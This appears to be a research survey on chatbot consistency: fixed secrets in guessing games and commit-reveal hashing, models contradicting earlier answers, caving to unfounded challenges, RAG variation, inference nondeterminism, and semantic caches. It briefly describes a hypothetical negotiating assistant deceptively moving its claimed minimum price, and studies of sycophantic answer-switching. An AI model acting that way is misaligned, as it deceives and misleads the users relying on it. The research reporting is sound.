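The lack of a fixed secret matters more when the host has a reason to prefer one outcome. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that always gives the answer that leaves the most numbers possible. It never contradicts itself, but players need 8.37 guesses on average, 41% more than with an honest host. In a negotiation, an assistant with no fixed minimum price could likewise respond to each offer by claiming that its minimum was slightly higher, and nothing it had said before would reveal that it had no fixed minimum.

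The medical exercise has a similar problem, even without a motive to cheat. Suppose a student narrows the hidden condition down to two possibilities and names one. If the model never chose a condition, its answer depends on whether it tends to confirm or deny suggestions. Both GPT-OSS models typically denied every candidate in that task when they had no private information, so a student could name a condition that fits every symptom and still be told it is wrong.

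### Fixing the secret in advance

Shanahan and colleagues suggested two simple remedies in 2023. A chatbot could write its chosen object in text hidden from the user, or put it in the visible conversation in encoded form. Baldelli and colleagues tested private notes, a version of hidden text. The notes help a model keep to its secret, but the user still has to trust that nobody changed them during the game.

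Kocakir and Ugurdag propose a system that the user can check. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text, or to find two texts that share a string. A game would proceed as follows:

1. A server picks the secret number at random, along with a long random value called a salt. It stores both where the model cannot read them.
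2. Before the first guess, the server publishes the hash of the salt and the number together.
3. For each guess, ordinary code calculates the score, and the model only reports it to the player.
4. At the end, the server reveals the number and the salt. The player's app computes the hash again and checks that it matches the published one.

The salt is necessary because there are only 27,216 possible numbers, and without it a player could hash them all in an instant and find the match. The published hash prevents the host from switching to another number later, and once the player knows the secret, anyone can check the scores too. The model does not receive the number before the end, so a player cannot prompt it to reveal the secret early.

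In a spoken game, the assistant would read out only the first eight characters of the hash, while the app shows the full string. Eight characters allow about 4.3 billion combinations, few enough for a dishonest host to search for another number and salt that match them, so the player needs to check the full hash.

A chatbot that prints a hash of its secret still needs to store the secret. When Baldelli and colleagues questioned Gemini about its missing Hangman word, it offered to restart the game and print a hash of a new word. The user could have checked the word against the hash at the end, but Gemini could not have recovered the word from the hash on the next turn. Printing the word in a code that the model can decode would solve that problem, although a determined user might decode it too.

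Kocakir and Ugurdag have not yet tested their system with a live assistant. Putting the secret in the developer's hidden instructions is simpler. This gives the model a fixed number to stay consistent with, but it must still score the guesses itself, and it may reveal the number if someone asks. If an assistant has no hidden storage, Kocakir and Ugurdag recommend that it admit this before the first guess and offer to be the guesser instead.

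## Contradicting an answer that is still in view, 2023 to 2026

A chatbot that plays Hangman without private notes has no record of the word it chose. In most conversations, though, the earlier answer is in the transcript, and models contradict it anyway. They may drop a correct answer because the user objects, even if the objection contains no evidence. They may also keep building on an early mistake after the user has supplied facts that show it is wrong. Reducing one fault can worsen the other, because a model that never changes an answer can't correct its mistakes.

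### The same task, whole or in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user reveals a task bit by bit. They split 600 instructions into short pieces. The instructions came from existing tests of programming, database queries, calls to outside programs, school mathematics, table captioning and document summarization. In one mathematics problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the user asks how long he needs to reach 60. The split version starts with the question alone, then adds the rate, the target and the melting separately.

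Each model received the original instruction, a list of all the pieces in one message, or at most one piece per turn. In the turn-by-turn version, another language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The tested model could attempt an answer at any turn, and the conversation ended as soon as an attempt was correct. It could therefore make several attempts, but only one when it received everything at once.

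Even so, performance fell by an average of 39% across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Models given the list kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the splitting itself did little harm. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote a correct database query 93.0% of the time from the original instruction, 86.5% from the list and 46.0% turn by turn. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

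Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). When the instruction was spread over several turns, good runs scored 16% lower than when it was given in full, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced GPT-4o's gap to 2.8 points with the full instruction, but a gap of around 30 points remained when the instruction came turn by turn. Outputs still vary somewhat at temperature 0, and a single different token in an early reply becomes part of the input for every later one.

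Another experiment suggests that the model's own replies are partly responsible for its lower scores in turn-by-turn conversations. When the simulated user repeated all the pieces in one message at the end of such a conversation, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%. When GPT-4o received the same pieces in one message with no conversation before it, it scored 90.9%. The final message contained everything the model needed in both cases, so the earlier conversation must have lowered the score.

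Laban and colleagues found that models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those answers when new facts arrive. Long replies add more assumptions, and models give too little weight to the middle turns. These problems arise when a new fact changes the whole answer. They did not occur when models translated a document two sentences at a time, because each new pair left the earlier translations valid.

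Newer models still have this weakness. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna when the models received the task in pieces.

### Giving way to an objection

By 2023 researchers had found that simply asking a model "Are you sure?" could make it revise its answer, often for the worse, as Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) recount in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*. In *Firm or Fickle?*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale. They asked six models multiple-choice questions and challenged each correct answer eight times, in random order. One challenge was "Are you sure?" and another suggested a particular wrong answer. Others insulted the model, claimed that most people disagreed,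 or pretended to agree with an answer the model had not given. None of the messages contained a reason to change, so any change was an unjustified self-contradiction.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 85% of the questions correctly at first, and GPT-4o answered 78%. Averaged over the eight challenges, these figures fell to 63% and 71%. Claude was more accurate at first but less consistent when challenged. On the questions it had initially got right, it therefore gave the right answer after about 74% of challenges, compared with about 91% for GPT-4o. Instructions that set a friendly tone lowered GPT-4o's average from 71% to 64%.

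Li, Krishnan and Padman gave the same test to nine reasoning models. The middle column below, calculated from their counts, shows how often a model kept a correct answer through all eight challenges.

| Model | Correct at first | Kept the answer throughout | Correct after a challenge, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89% | 95% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83% | 94% | 98.9% |
| Grok-3 | 85% | 93% | 97.7% |
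| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 87% | 96.3% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92% | 86% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 84% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-3 | 90% | 80% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 60% | 89.9% |
| Claude 4.5 | 95% | 48% | 86.3% |

Eight of the nine did better than GPT-4o on a score that gives early rounds more weight. If sᵢ is 1 when the answer in round i is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is:

s₀ + s₁γ + s₂γ² + …

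Because γ is less than ½, an error in one round counts more than errors in all later rounds combined. The improvements over GPT-4o were small to moderate, and Claude 4.5 showed none. Reasoning seems to help a model keep a correct answer, but it clearly isn't enough.

Most of the changes were temporary. In half the cases where Claude 4.5 abandoned a correct answer, it was wrong for at least two rounds and then returned to the correct one. A user would have seen it contradict itself twice, but a test of only the final answer would have marked it correct. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective challenges for every model. Claiming to be an expert was the least effective overall.

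Both studies challenged only correct answers, so a model that ignored every objection would have had a perfect score. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, also followed up wrong answers. They repeated one short message nine times after each question. On mathematics questions, "You are wrong" lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy from 41.0% to 29.1% at its worst, and "Are you sure?" lowered it from 41.4% to 36.4%. Repeating the question without a challenge changed accuracy by no more than 2.8%, so the length of the conversation was not the main cause of these drops.

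He and colleagues describe the changes with two probabilities. In each round, a right answer becomes wrong with probability p, and a wrong one becomes right with probability q. If the accuracy is now a, the accuracy in the next round is:

a(1 − p) + (1 − a)q

Suppose p is 0.10 and q is 0.05. An accuracy of 60% falls to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 56%, and keeps falling towards q / (p + q), which is one third. An accuracy of 10% rises to 13.5% and keeps rising towards the same limit. He and colleagues saw GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rise from about 10% to about 12% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. This needn't mean that the model reasons better when challenged, since random changes would also turn some wrong answers into right ones.

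The formula also shows how a stable score can hide contradictions. Once accuracy has settled at one third, 3.3% of all answers go from right to wrong in each round and 3.3% go from wrong to right. The score stays the same, but the model still changes one answer in 15 each round, not counting any changes from one wrong answer to another.

### Telling good suggestions from bad ones

A good assistant should change its answer when the user suggests something better and keep it otherwise. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical multiple-choice questions. A model first chose between a wrong answer and "none of the above". If it correctly chose "none of the above", the researchers offered another option in the next message, either the right answer or a second wrong one, and asked whether it would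 switch.

| Model | Switched to a wrong suggestion | Switched to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 93.1% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 49.2% | 47.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 36.3% | 65.7% |

These figures are for questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. If half of a user's suggestions are right, a switch by GPT-5.2 leads to the right answer 93.1 / (93.1 + 4.2), or about 96%, of the time. For Qwen 3 32B the figure is 49%, so its switching is no guide to whether the suggestion was right. Guo and colleagues call this blind switching. Only the 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 3 and two very small models came close to accepting right and wrong suggestions at equal rates. Most models accepted right suggestions more often, although even GPT-5.2 accepted about a fifth of the wrong ones on two other sets of questions.

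In a longer version of the test, each turn offered another wrong option until none remained. On the licensing-exam questions, when the right answer was available from the start, models chose it and kept it to the end in 41% of cases on average. When "none of the above" was correct, they kept to it in only 25%. Guo and colleagues suspect that this is partly caused by training on human ratings, which can reward agreeing with the user.

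A question with four options requires three stick-or-switch decisions in this test, so choosing at random at each one would preserve the right answer 12.5% of the time. On two of the question sets, the three Qwen 3 models preserved it in 12.8% to 13.5% of cases, although they answered more than half of the same questions correctly when they saw all the options together. Results this close to chance at all three model sizes suggest that the format confused the models, because a model that simply deferred to the user would have switched more often than not.

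### Holding on to an early mistake

Huang and colleagues, who found that one-sentence summaries often worked as well as full replies, also looked for cases where the full replies caused harm. In one real conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data in two dimensions, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a setting that belonged in the UMAP code, which caused a bug. Without its previous reply in the context, it wrote the new code correctly.

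Huang and colleagues had a language model check 729 of GPT-5.2's replies in 150 real conversations for errors of this kind. It found them in 14.3% of the replies and 39% of the conversations. Most often, GPT-5.2 stuck to the content or style of an earlier reply when the user had asked for something else. In 27 cases, its reply was consistent with an earlier one but wrong, because it repeated a false statement it had made there.

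When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the checker no longer found any of the 96 errors they retested. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can hardly repeat a false statement that is no longer in its context, and some cases chosen for their errors would come out right on a rerun anyway. The replacement did show how readily a model treats text attributed to it in the transcript as its own. In one reply, GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies", though it had not written the replacement text.

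Removing all the model's replies while keeping the user's messages lowered quality only modestly. Keeping just the latest exchange often worked as well as keeping everything. This is partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense by themselves. Others gave enough detail for the model to start again without its previous attempt.

Li, Li and colleagues tested the effect of a model's own replies more directly. They took 2,973 finished conversations in which users had revealed a task in pieces, and replaced every assistant reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged". The same model then wrote the last reply again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577.

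That small average combines large gains and losses. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling outside programs and fell by 0.133 on programming. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 over all six tasks, while the other four models improved. On the tasks with a simple right or wrong result, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

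To find out which replies mattered, Li, Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. The model then rewrote all its later replies to the same user messages. On average, 57.6% of the replacements in a conversation made no difference to the final score, 31.5% improved it and 10.8% lowered it. At least one replacement helped in 151 of the conversations, and in 100 of those several did so, which means there was usually no single turn where the conversation went wrong. A reply's distance from the end had almost no bearing on whether replacing it helped.

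Conversations chosen because they failed tend to do better on any second attempt, so Li, Li and colleagues also reran 40 of them without changing the reply in question. Replacing the reply still did better than rerunning with the same reply by 0.085 on average, so the gain was not just luck. Without this control, the gain across all 237 conversations was 0.148, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the 40 all came from one model, Qwen3-14B.

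### When the consistent answer is wrong

The snowball problem shows how a model can be consistent with its earlier answer and still be wrong. Suppose the user says only that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. The assistant replies that he needs three hours, which is correct on those facts. The user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, leaving a gain of 12, so Jay needs five hours.

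| Next reply | Correct? | Relation to the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| He still needs three hours. | No | Consistent |
| He needs 4.2 hours. | No | Contradicts it |
| He needs five hours. | Yes | Contradicts it |
| The melting changes my earlier figure, so he needs five hours. | Yes | A justified revision |

The figure of 4.2 hours comes from accepting the new fact while keeping the old answer. After three hours, 24 snowballs have melted, and making 24 more takes 1.2 hours. But snowballs continue to melt during that time, so Jay would have only about 50. The model treated its earlier result as a fixed starting point when it should have reworked the whole problem.

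The third and fourth replies would get the same score on a math test, but only the fourth explains what happened to the earlier answer of three hours. A model whose first reply has been replaced with "Acknowledged" can easily reach five hours, perhaps more easily than before, but it cannot know that it needs to correct what it told the user.

The assistant could also have avoided the problem at the start by saying that Jay needs three hours if none of the snowballs melt. That answer would have remained true. Asking whether anything else affected the total would have worked too, but it would have taken an extra turn.

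### Would more memory help?

In the experiment with 2,973 conversations, deleting a model's earlier replies slightly improved results on average. If forgetting were the main reason long conversations go wrong, deletion should have made results worse. The finding seriously challenges the idea that chatbots would become reliable if they could see more of what they had said. Laban and colleagues advise users who are getting nowhere to ask the model to put together everything they have told it and to take the result to a new conversation, which keeps the user's facts but not the model's earlier attempts.

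Advocates of more memory can object that neither Li, Li and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues counted contradictions. Li, Li and colleagues scored how well the last reply completed the task. Deleting earlier replies could raise both the scores and the number of contradictions, for example if a model changed its answer from "three hours" to "five hours" without explanation.

I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it doesn't restore the original idea. Whether a model needs its earlier answer depends on what makes that answer right. The time Jay needs follows from what the user has said, so a model can work it out again without its first answer. A chatbot's job or home town depends only on its persona and its earlier replies. The same is true when an assistant has picked one of two equally good walking routes. Without a record of such a choice, a model can repeat it only by chance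 or because it tends to choose the same way.

The tasks in these experiments mostly have answers that follow from the user's messages, so the model's own replies matter least there. Programming may be a partial exception, because earlier code contains many choices that the user never specified. This could be why scores fell without the earlier replies, though Li, Li and colleagues did not test that explanation.

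### Teaching models when to change an answer

*Firm or Fickle?* proposes one way to make a model less likely to give up its answers when challenged, which is to attach a confidence score to each earlier answer in the context. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens. With these scores added, GPT-4o's average accuracy under challenge rose from 71.3% to 74.8%, and its accuracy barely declined over the eight rounds.

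The method did not work for reasoning models. Li, Krishnan and Padman found almost no correlation (0.07) between the models' confidence and whether their answers were right. After a long chain of reasoning, a model's confidence is nearly always high, even when its conclusion is wrong. Random confidence scores helped more than the real ones, which suggests that any benefit came from something other than the information in the scores.

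Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models not to answer too early. They built their method on the fact that a model does much better when it receives the whole task at once, and used its own performance in that situation as the example to follow. The training has two stages:

1. The model learns from sample conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing detail, and answers only when it has everything it needs.
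2. The model goes through a conversation in pieces and writes its own replies along the way. At the final turn, training compares the probabilities it gives to each token of the answer with those that the original model gives after reading all the pieces in one message. It then adjusts the model to bring the two closer together.

The measure of distance in the second stage is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, it is:

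½ Σ p log(p / m) + ½ Σ q log(q / m)

Suppose the original model, given all the facts in one message, assigns "five" a probability of 0.9 and "three" 0.1. The model in the conversation has already said "three" and assigns each answer 0.5. The divergence between them is then about 0.10. If training moves the second model's probabilities to 0.8 for "five" and 0.2 for "three", the divergence falls to about 0.01, and it reaches zero when the two models' probabilities match. The training weakens the earlier answer's influence without anyone labeling that answer a mistake.

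Chen and colleagues tried this on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On school mathematics problems given in pieces, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as its 71.5% with all the pieces in one message. With the first stage alone, it reached only 55.6%. All five models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message accuracy, and four of them also used fewer tokens per conversation. However, the smallest model's single-message accuracy fell by 7.6 points.

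The simulated users in this experiment were cooperative and eventually supplied every fact. In a small extra test, they gave some false figures and corrected them later, and the trained Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as before. Chen and colleagues did not test users who object without a reason, so the training may not help a model that changes its answer when asked "Are you sure?"

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it what to write, is harder to apply to whole conversations, because it is hard to tell which turn earned a single reward given at the end. Training a model to keep to a persona is easier, because a program can score every line. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, the 2025 paper that lists several meanings of consistency, describes training models to play a patient, a student and a chat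 partner. The reward is based on automatic checks of whether each line agrees with the persona and with earlier lines. According to the paper, this reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. Scores from automatic checks can be too high when a system has learned to satisfy those checks, as Nie and colleagues found when they used the same contradiction detector to choose replies and to grade them.

Other researchers repair the conversation after a failure without changing the model. In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) consider an assistant that searches for a flight. The user says "Not before 6 p.m.", and the assistant wrongly records that the flight should leave before 6. When the user rejects its proposal, the rejection shows that something is wrong but not which of the assistant's conclusions caused the error. Starting again would discard the correct conclusions too.

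Their method estimates how likely each possible flight is to be the one the user really wants. The probability that a recorded conclusion is wrong is the total probability of the flights it rules out. Suppose three flights remain possible. One, with probability 0.6, conflicts only with the recorded time. Another, with probability 0.3, conflicts only with the recorded price limit, and the last, with probability 0.1, conflicts with both. The recorded time is then wrong with probability 0.7 and the price limit with probability 0.4. These add up to more than 1 because both can be wrong at the same time.

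If the highest probability is above a threshold, the system deletes that conclusion. If it is somewhat lower, the system asks the user to confirm it, and if it is very low, keeps everything. In conversations where a language model made its own mistakes, this led to the right answer in 46% to 79% fewer additional turns than the best alternative. Morosini and colleagues assume that users answer the confirmation questions correctly. The repair also begins only when the user rejects a proposal, so someone who didn't notice the departure time and booked the afternoon flight would get no help.

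## Stored answers inside generative systems, 2020 to 2026

Training and repair both try to make a generator more consistent. Developers can also leave it less to decide, by having the system look up a document or a finished reply. Retrieve and Refine gave a generator a stored reply to work from in 2018. Present systems use stored text on a much larger scale, in designs that people easily confuse:

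- **Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG):** the system fetches documents, and a language model reads them and writes a new reply.
- **Semantic cache:** the system returns, word for word, a reply that a model wrote earlier to a question that seems similar.
- **Approved-answer system:** a language model works out what the user is asking, and the system returns a reply that a person has written.

A RAG system is still generation-based, because it retrieves material for the model to read and not the reply itself.

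### Fetching documents and writing the reply

A RAG system searches a collection for the passages that best match a question, usually by comparing vectors as a bi-encoder does. It puts the top few into the model's context with the question, and the model writes its reply.

If a document gives a shop's opening hours, the model no longer has to rely on its training data for them, and correcting the document should correct later answers. But two wordings of a question can retrieve different passages, and the model can write different replies from the same passages.

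*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from Capital One and the University of Maryland, measures these two faults separately. The researchers asked a RAG system questions from six datasets, wording each question five ways. For each wording, the system retrieved five Wikipedia passages and Llama 3.1 8B answered without random sampling. Another model judged how far the answers conveyed the same information. The researchers then repeated the test with the same passages for every wording of a question.

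| Question collection | Overlap between the passages retrieved | Agreement, each wording with its own passages | Agreement, same passages for all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 32.5% | 77.8% | 88.5% |
| HotpotQA | 46.0% | 62.5% | 71.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 52.4% | 65.5% | 76.4% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |
| ELI5 | 27.1% | 62.8% | 74.2% |
| Natural Questions | 38.9% | 53.2% | 68.2% |

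The overlap is the number of passages on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. Two lists of five that share three passages have an overlap of 3/7, or 43%.

Keeping the passages the same removed between a quarter and a half of the disagreement between answers. The rest came from the generator, whose answers varied with the wording of the question even when the evidence was identical. A larger model would probably do better. Some of the disagreement is harmless, since two long answers can both be right and mention different things. Rewording the questions hardly changed average accuracy.

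They then trained the generator to give similar answers to different wordings of the same question. It wrote several answers to each wording, and each answer's reward was its average similarity to the answers for the other wordings. On TriviaQA, where the reward also counted correctness, agreement rose from 77.8% to 91.3% and exact-match accuracy from 56% to 77%. On Natural Questions, where it did not, agreement rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, while accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. To discourage the model from earning the similarity reward by giving the same vague answer to everything, the researchers penalised it for moving too far from the original model.

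### RAG on later turns

A follow-up question makes the search harder, because the words that matter may be in an earlier message. *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this, built at IBM. Paid annotators held 110 conversations with a live RAG assistant, correcting the passages it found and editing 92% of its replies. The conversations covered Wikipedia articles, personal finance, government pages and technical documentation, and averaged 7.7 questions each. Each of the test's 842 tasks consists of one question and the conversation before it.

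The best of three search methods found 89% of the relevant passages in its top five results for opening questions, but only 47% for later questions.

Searching with the whole conversation gave worse results than searching with only the latest message, often because it kept returning the same passages. Results were best when a language model first rewrote the latest message as a question that could stand alone. After an exchange about who runs Apple, for example, the model rewrote "its address?" as a question about Apple's address. Across all questions, rewriting raised the share of relevant passages found from 49% to 52%.

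Missing context explains little of the drop. Later questions that made sense by themselves reached only 48%, compared with 42% for those that did not. The annotators' method may account for some of the rest, because they started from prepared questions and then varied the later ones so that they would require new passages.

Even when Katsis and colleagues supplied the right passages, nearly all of the nine models did worse after the opening question. The models also tended to answer questions whose answers were not in the passages. The test scores faithfulness to the passages and the earlier turns together, so the scores do not show how often a reply contradicted a previous one.

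Those models date from 2024. In a 2026 competition on the same kind of task, again with passages supplied, the winning team scored 0.7827 and the best baseline 0.6390. In *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026), seven language models wrote candidate replies under two sets of instructions, and GPT-4o-mini picked one. This system also selects its reply, but from candidates written moments earlier. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a follow-up test with 666 tasks, reports that RAG conversations are still difficult for language models.

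### Different answers at temperature zero

A system given the same question and passages at a temperature of 0 should at least give exactly the same answer each time, but commercial services often do not. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) explains why.

Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of any number. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Language models add up very long lists of rounded numbers, so a different order gives slightly different scores for the next token.

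"Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference" (2025) shows that a language model can answer the same prompt differently, even without random sampling, mainly because the number of requests the server handles together varies. The fastest way to divide up the sums depends on the size of this batch, and dividing them differently can slightly change the results. A tiny change can reverse a near tie between two tokens, and the rest of the text may then differ too. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is, although nothing from other users' messages enters it. People usually blame the graphics processor's many parallel units, which may finish in a different order each time, but this explanation is mostly wrong. Running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one of these processors gave exactly the same result every time.

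Horace He asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

When He used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it took 42 seconds instead of 26 to generate 1,000 short replies. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of 34.35% for its own server software.

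Both birthplaces are correct, so those texts do not contradict each other on that point. Rounding can have larger effects in a model that reasons at length before it answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one such model's accuracy varied by up to 9% with the batch size and the number and type of processors, even with greedy decoding.

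The fix guarantees the same output only for the same input. It would help two users who type identical questions into new chats. It does not guarantee the same answer when a user rewords the question or repeats it later in the same conversation, when the input also includes the earlier question and answer.

### Reusing an earlier reply

A semantic cache avoids this variation by not generating a second reply at all:

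1. A network turns the new question into a vector.
2. The system finds the stored question with the most similar vector, usually by cosine similarity.
3. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the system returns the reply stored with that question.
4. If not, a language model writes a reply, and the system normally stores it with the new question.

Everyone whose question matches the same stored entry gets the same text, however they phrased it. But similar questions can need different replies. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives the example of pausing a subscription and cancelling one.

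Suppose the cache holds the question "How do I cancel my subscription?" with instructions for cancelling, and each question has a vector of three numbers. The numbers measure how much the question is about subscriptions, how much it is about ending something, and how chatty it is. The stored question has the vector (0.9, 0.4, 0.1).

| New question | Vector | Similarity to the stored question | Would the stored reply be right? |
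|---|---|---|---|
| What's the deal with getting out of my subscription? | (0.8, 0.5, 0.4) | 0.95 | Yes |
| How do I pause my subscription? | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.98 | No |

For the chatty question, the products add up to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96. The vectors have lengths of 0.990 and 1.025, so the similarity is 0.96 / (0.990 × 1.025), or about 0.95.

With a threshold of 0.90, the cache answers both questions, and the user who wanted a break gets instructions for cancelling. A threshold of 0.97 is worse because it rejects the correct match and keeps the false one. At 0.99, the cache answers neither. No threshold accepts the correct match and rejects the false one, because changing one word can alter a question's meaning more than rewording it completely does.

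Real systems sometimes return the wrong stored answer. In a banking test described on the technology site InfoQ, a customer who no longer wanted a card got instructions for closing an investment account. The system had scored the match at 88.7% similarity.

Xin and Abouelseoud measured the errors on 60,000 chat prompts and 150,000 search queries. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the chance that a cached reply is wrong.

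| Requests | Threshold | Answered from the cache | Wrong, out of all requests | Wrong, out of cached replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Chat prompts | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7% |
| Chat prompts | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Search queries | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40% |
| Search queries | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Search queries | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 13% |

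On the chat prompts, raising the threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the use of the cache without making its replies more reliable. There are probably fewer true errors than the table suggests, because a human check found that the labels for very similar questions were often unreliable. Even so, a threshold is clearly an imprecise way to screen out wrong replies. *TweakLLM* (2025) found that about one in ten cache hits on Quora questions gave a wrong reply at a threshold of 0.70. To address this, it uses a small language model to adapt the stored reply to the new question, which brings back some of the variation that a cache avoids.

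Xin and Abouelseoud instead added a small model that checks borderline matches before the system returns them. A ready-made checker improved results on the chat prompts but made them worse overall on the search queries. After training on examples from each dataset, the checker let the cache answer more requests at the same error rate in all 18 tests. The gain was at most 6.9 percentage points, whereas a perfect checker could have added 20.6 points on the chat prompts and 27.9 on the search queries.

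A threshold that works for one service may fail for another. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) tested caches on five streams of questions, with wrong answers limited to 0.5%, 1% or 2% of requests. Fixed thresholds between 0.97 and 0.99 met the limit in only 9 or 10 of the 15 tests, and the 0.97 threshold once produced more than ten times the permitted share of wrong answers. To estimate its errors, the paper's own system sometimes sends the language model a question that the cache could have answered. This system met every limit, but at 1% it could answer only 25.5% of chat prompts and 6.9% of search queries from the cache.

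### Caches in the middle of a conversation

A cache that compares only the latest messages has the same weakness as single-turn matching in early retrieval systems. Atalar, Beyene and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Semantic Caching for Low-Cost LLM Serving*, point out that "Yes, that's right" needs a different reply in every ticket booking. A cached reply could confirm the wrong film, even though the assistant had just named the right one.

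*ContextCache* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes the earlier turns in the comparison. This helps, but similarity is still a poor guide to whether a stored reply is acceptable. Atalar and colleagues matched follow-up messages, with their histories, to the nearest ones in other conversations and had a language model judge whether each stored reply was acceptable. Given one acceptable match and one unacceptable match, similarity ranked the acceptable one higher only 62% to 74% of the time, depending on the kind of conversation, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on the judge's decisions did better by 6 to 20 points.

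With room for 1,000 stored replies, one cache avoided 35% to 41% of the cost of generating replies in tutoring and ticket-booking conversations, compared with at most 25% for other caches. However, 8.2% of requests in one kind of conversation and 13.1% in the other received an unacceptable reply.

These experiments replay recorded conversations, on the assumption that a cached reply does not change the later turns. In a live chat, a wrong cached reply becomes part of the transcript, and the model might build on it as it does on its own mistakes.

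### Replies that a person has written

An approved-answer system might give a language model the conversation so far and a numbered list of approved replies, including one about cancelling a subscription and one about pausing it. The model returns only a number, and ordinary code prints the matching reply. If nothing on the list fits, the system shows a message saying so or transfers the user to a staff member.

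Because the model can use the whole conversation, it has a good chance of distinguishing "pause" from "cancel" and of understanding "how do I do that?" It cannot invent a refund or change a dose, because it writes no text that the user sees. It can still pick the wrong reply, and two approved replies may disagree, especially if different people wrote them in different years. A fixed reply cannot reflect what the user has just said unless its author left a slot for it.

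Some health chatbots combine approved text with generated text. *Engaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based chatbots in digital health*, a review, describes QuitBot, an app for people quitting smoking. It answers common questions from a library of scripted replies and uses a version of GPT-3.5 for the rest. If a user asks the same question in two ways and only one matches the library, the scripted and generated answers may conflict. Wysa, a mental-health app, draws on exercises and dialogues that clinicians have vetted, but language models choose or phrase the replies. When a model rephrases a reply, clinicians have approved the content but not the exact wording.

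There seem to be few published measurements of how consistent such health chatbots are. A design from Apple gives some idea of how widely a system can reuse vetted replies. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cache with two parts, one for vetted replies to common questions and one for replies that a model wrote for recent users. When a question falls just short of matching a vetted one, the user gets an ordinary cached or generated reply. In the background, a language model then judges whether the vetted reply would have been suitable. If so, the system stores it for the next person who asks in that way.

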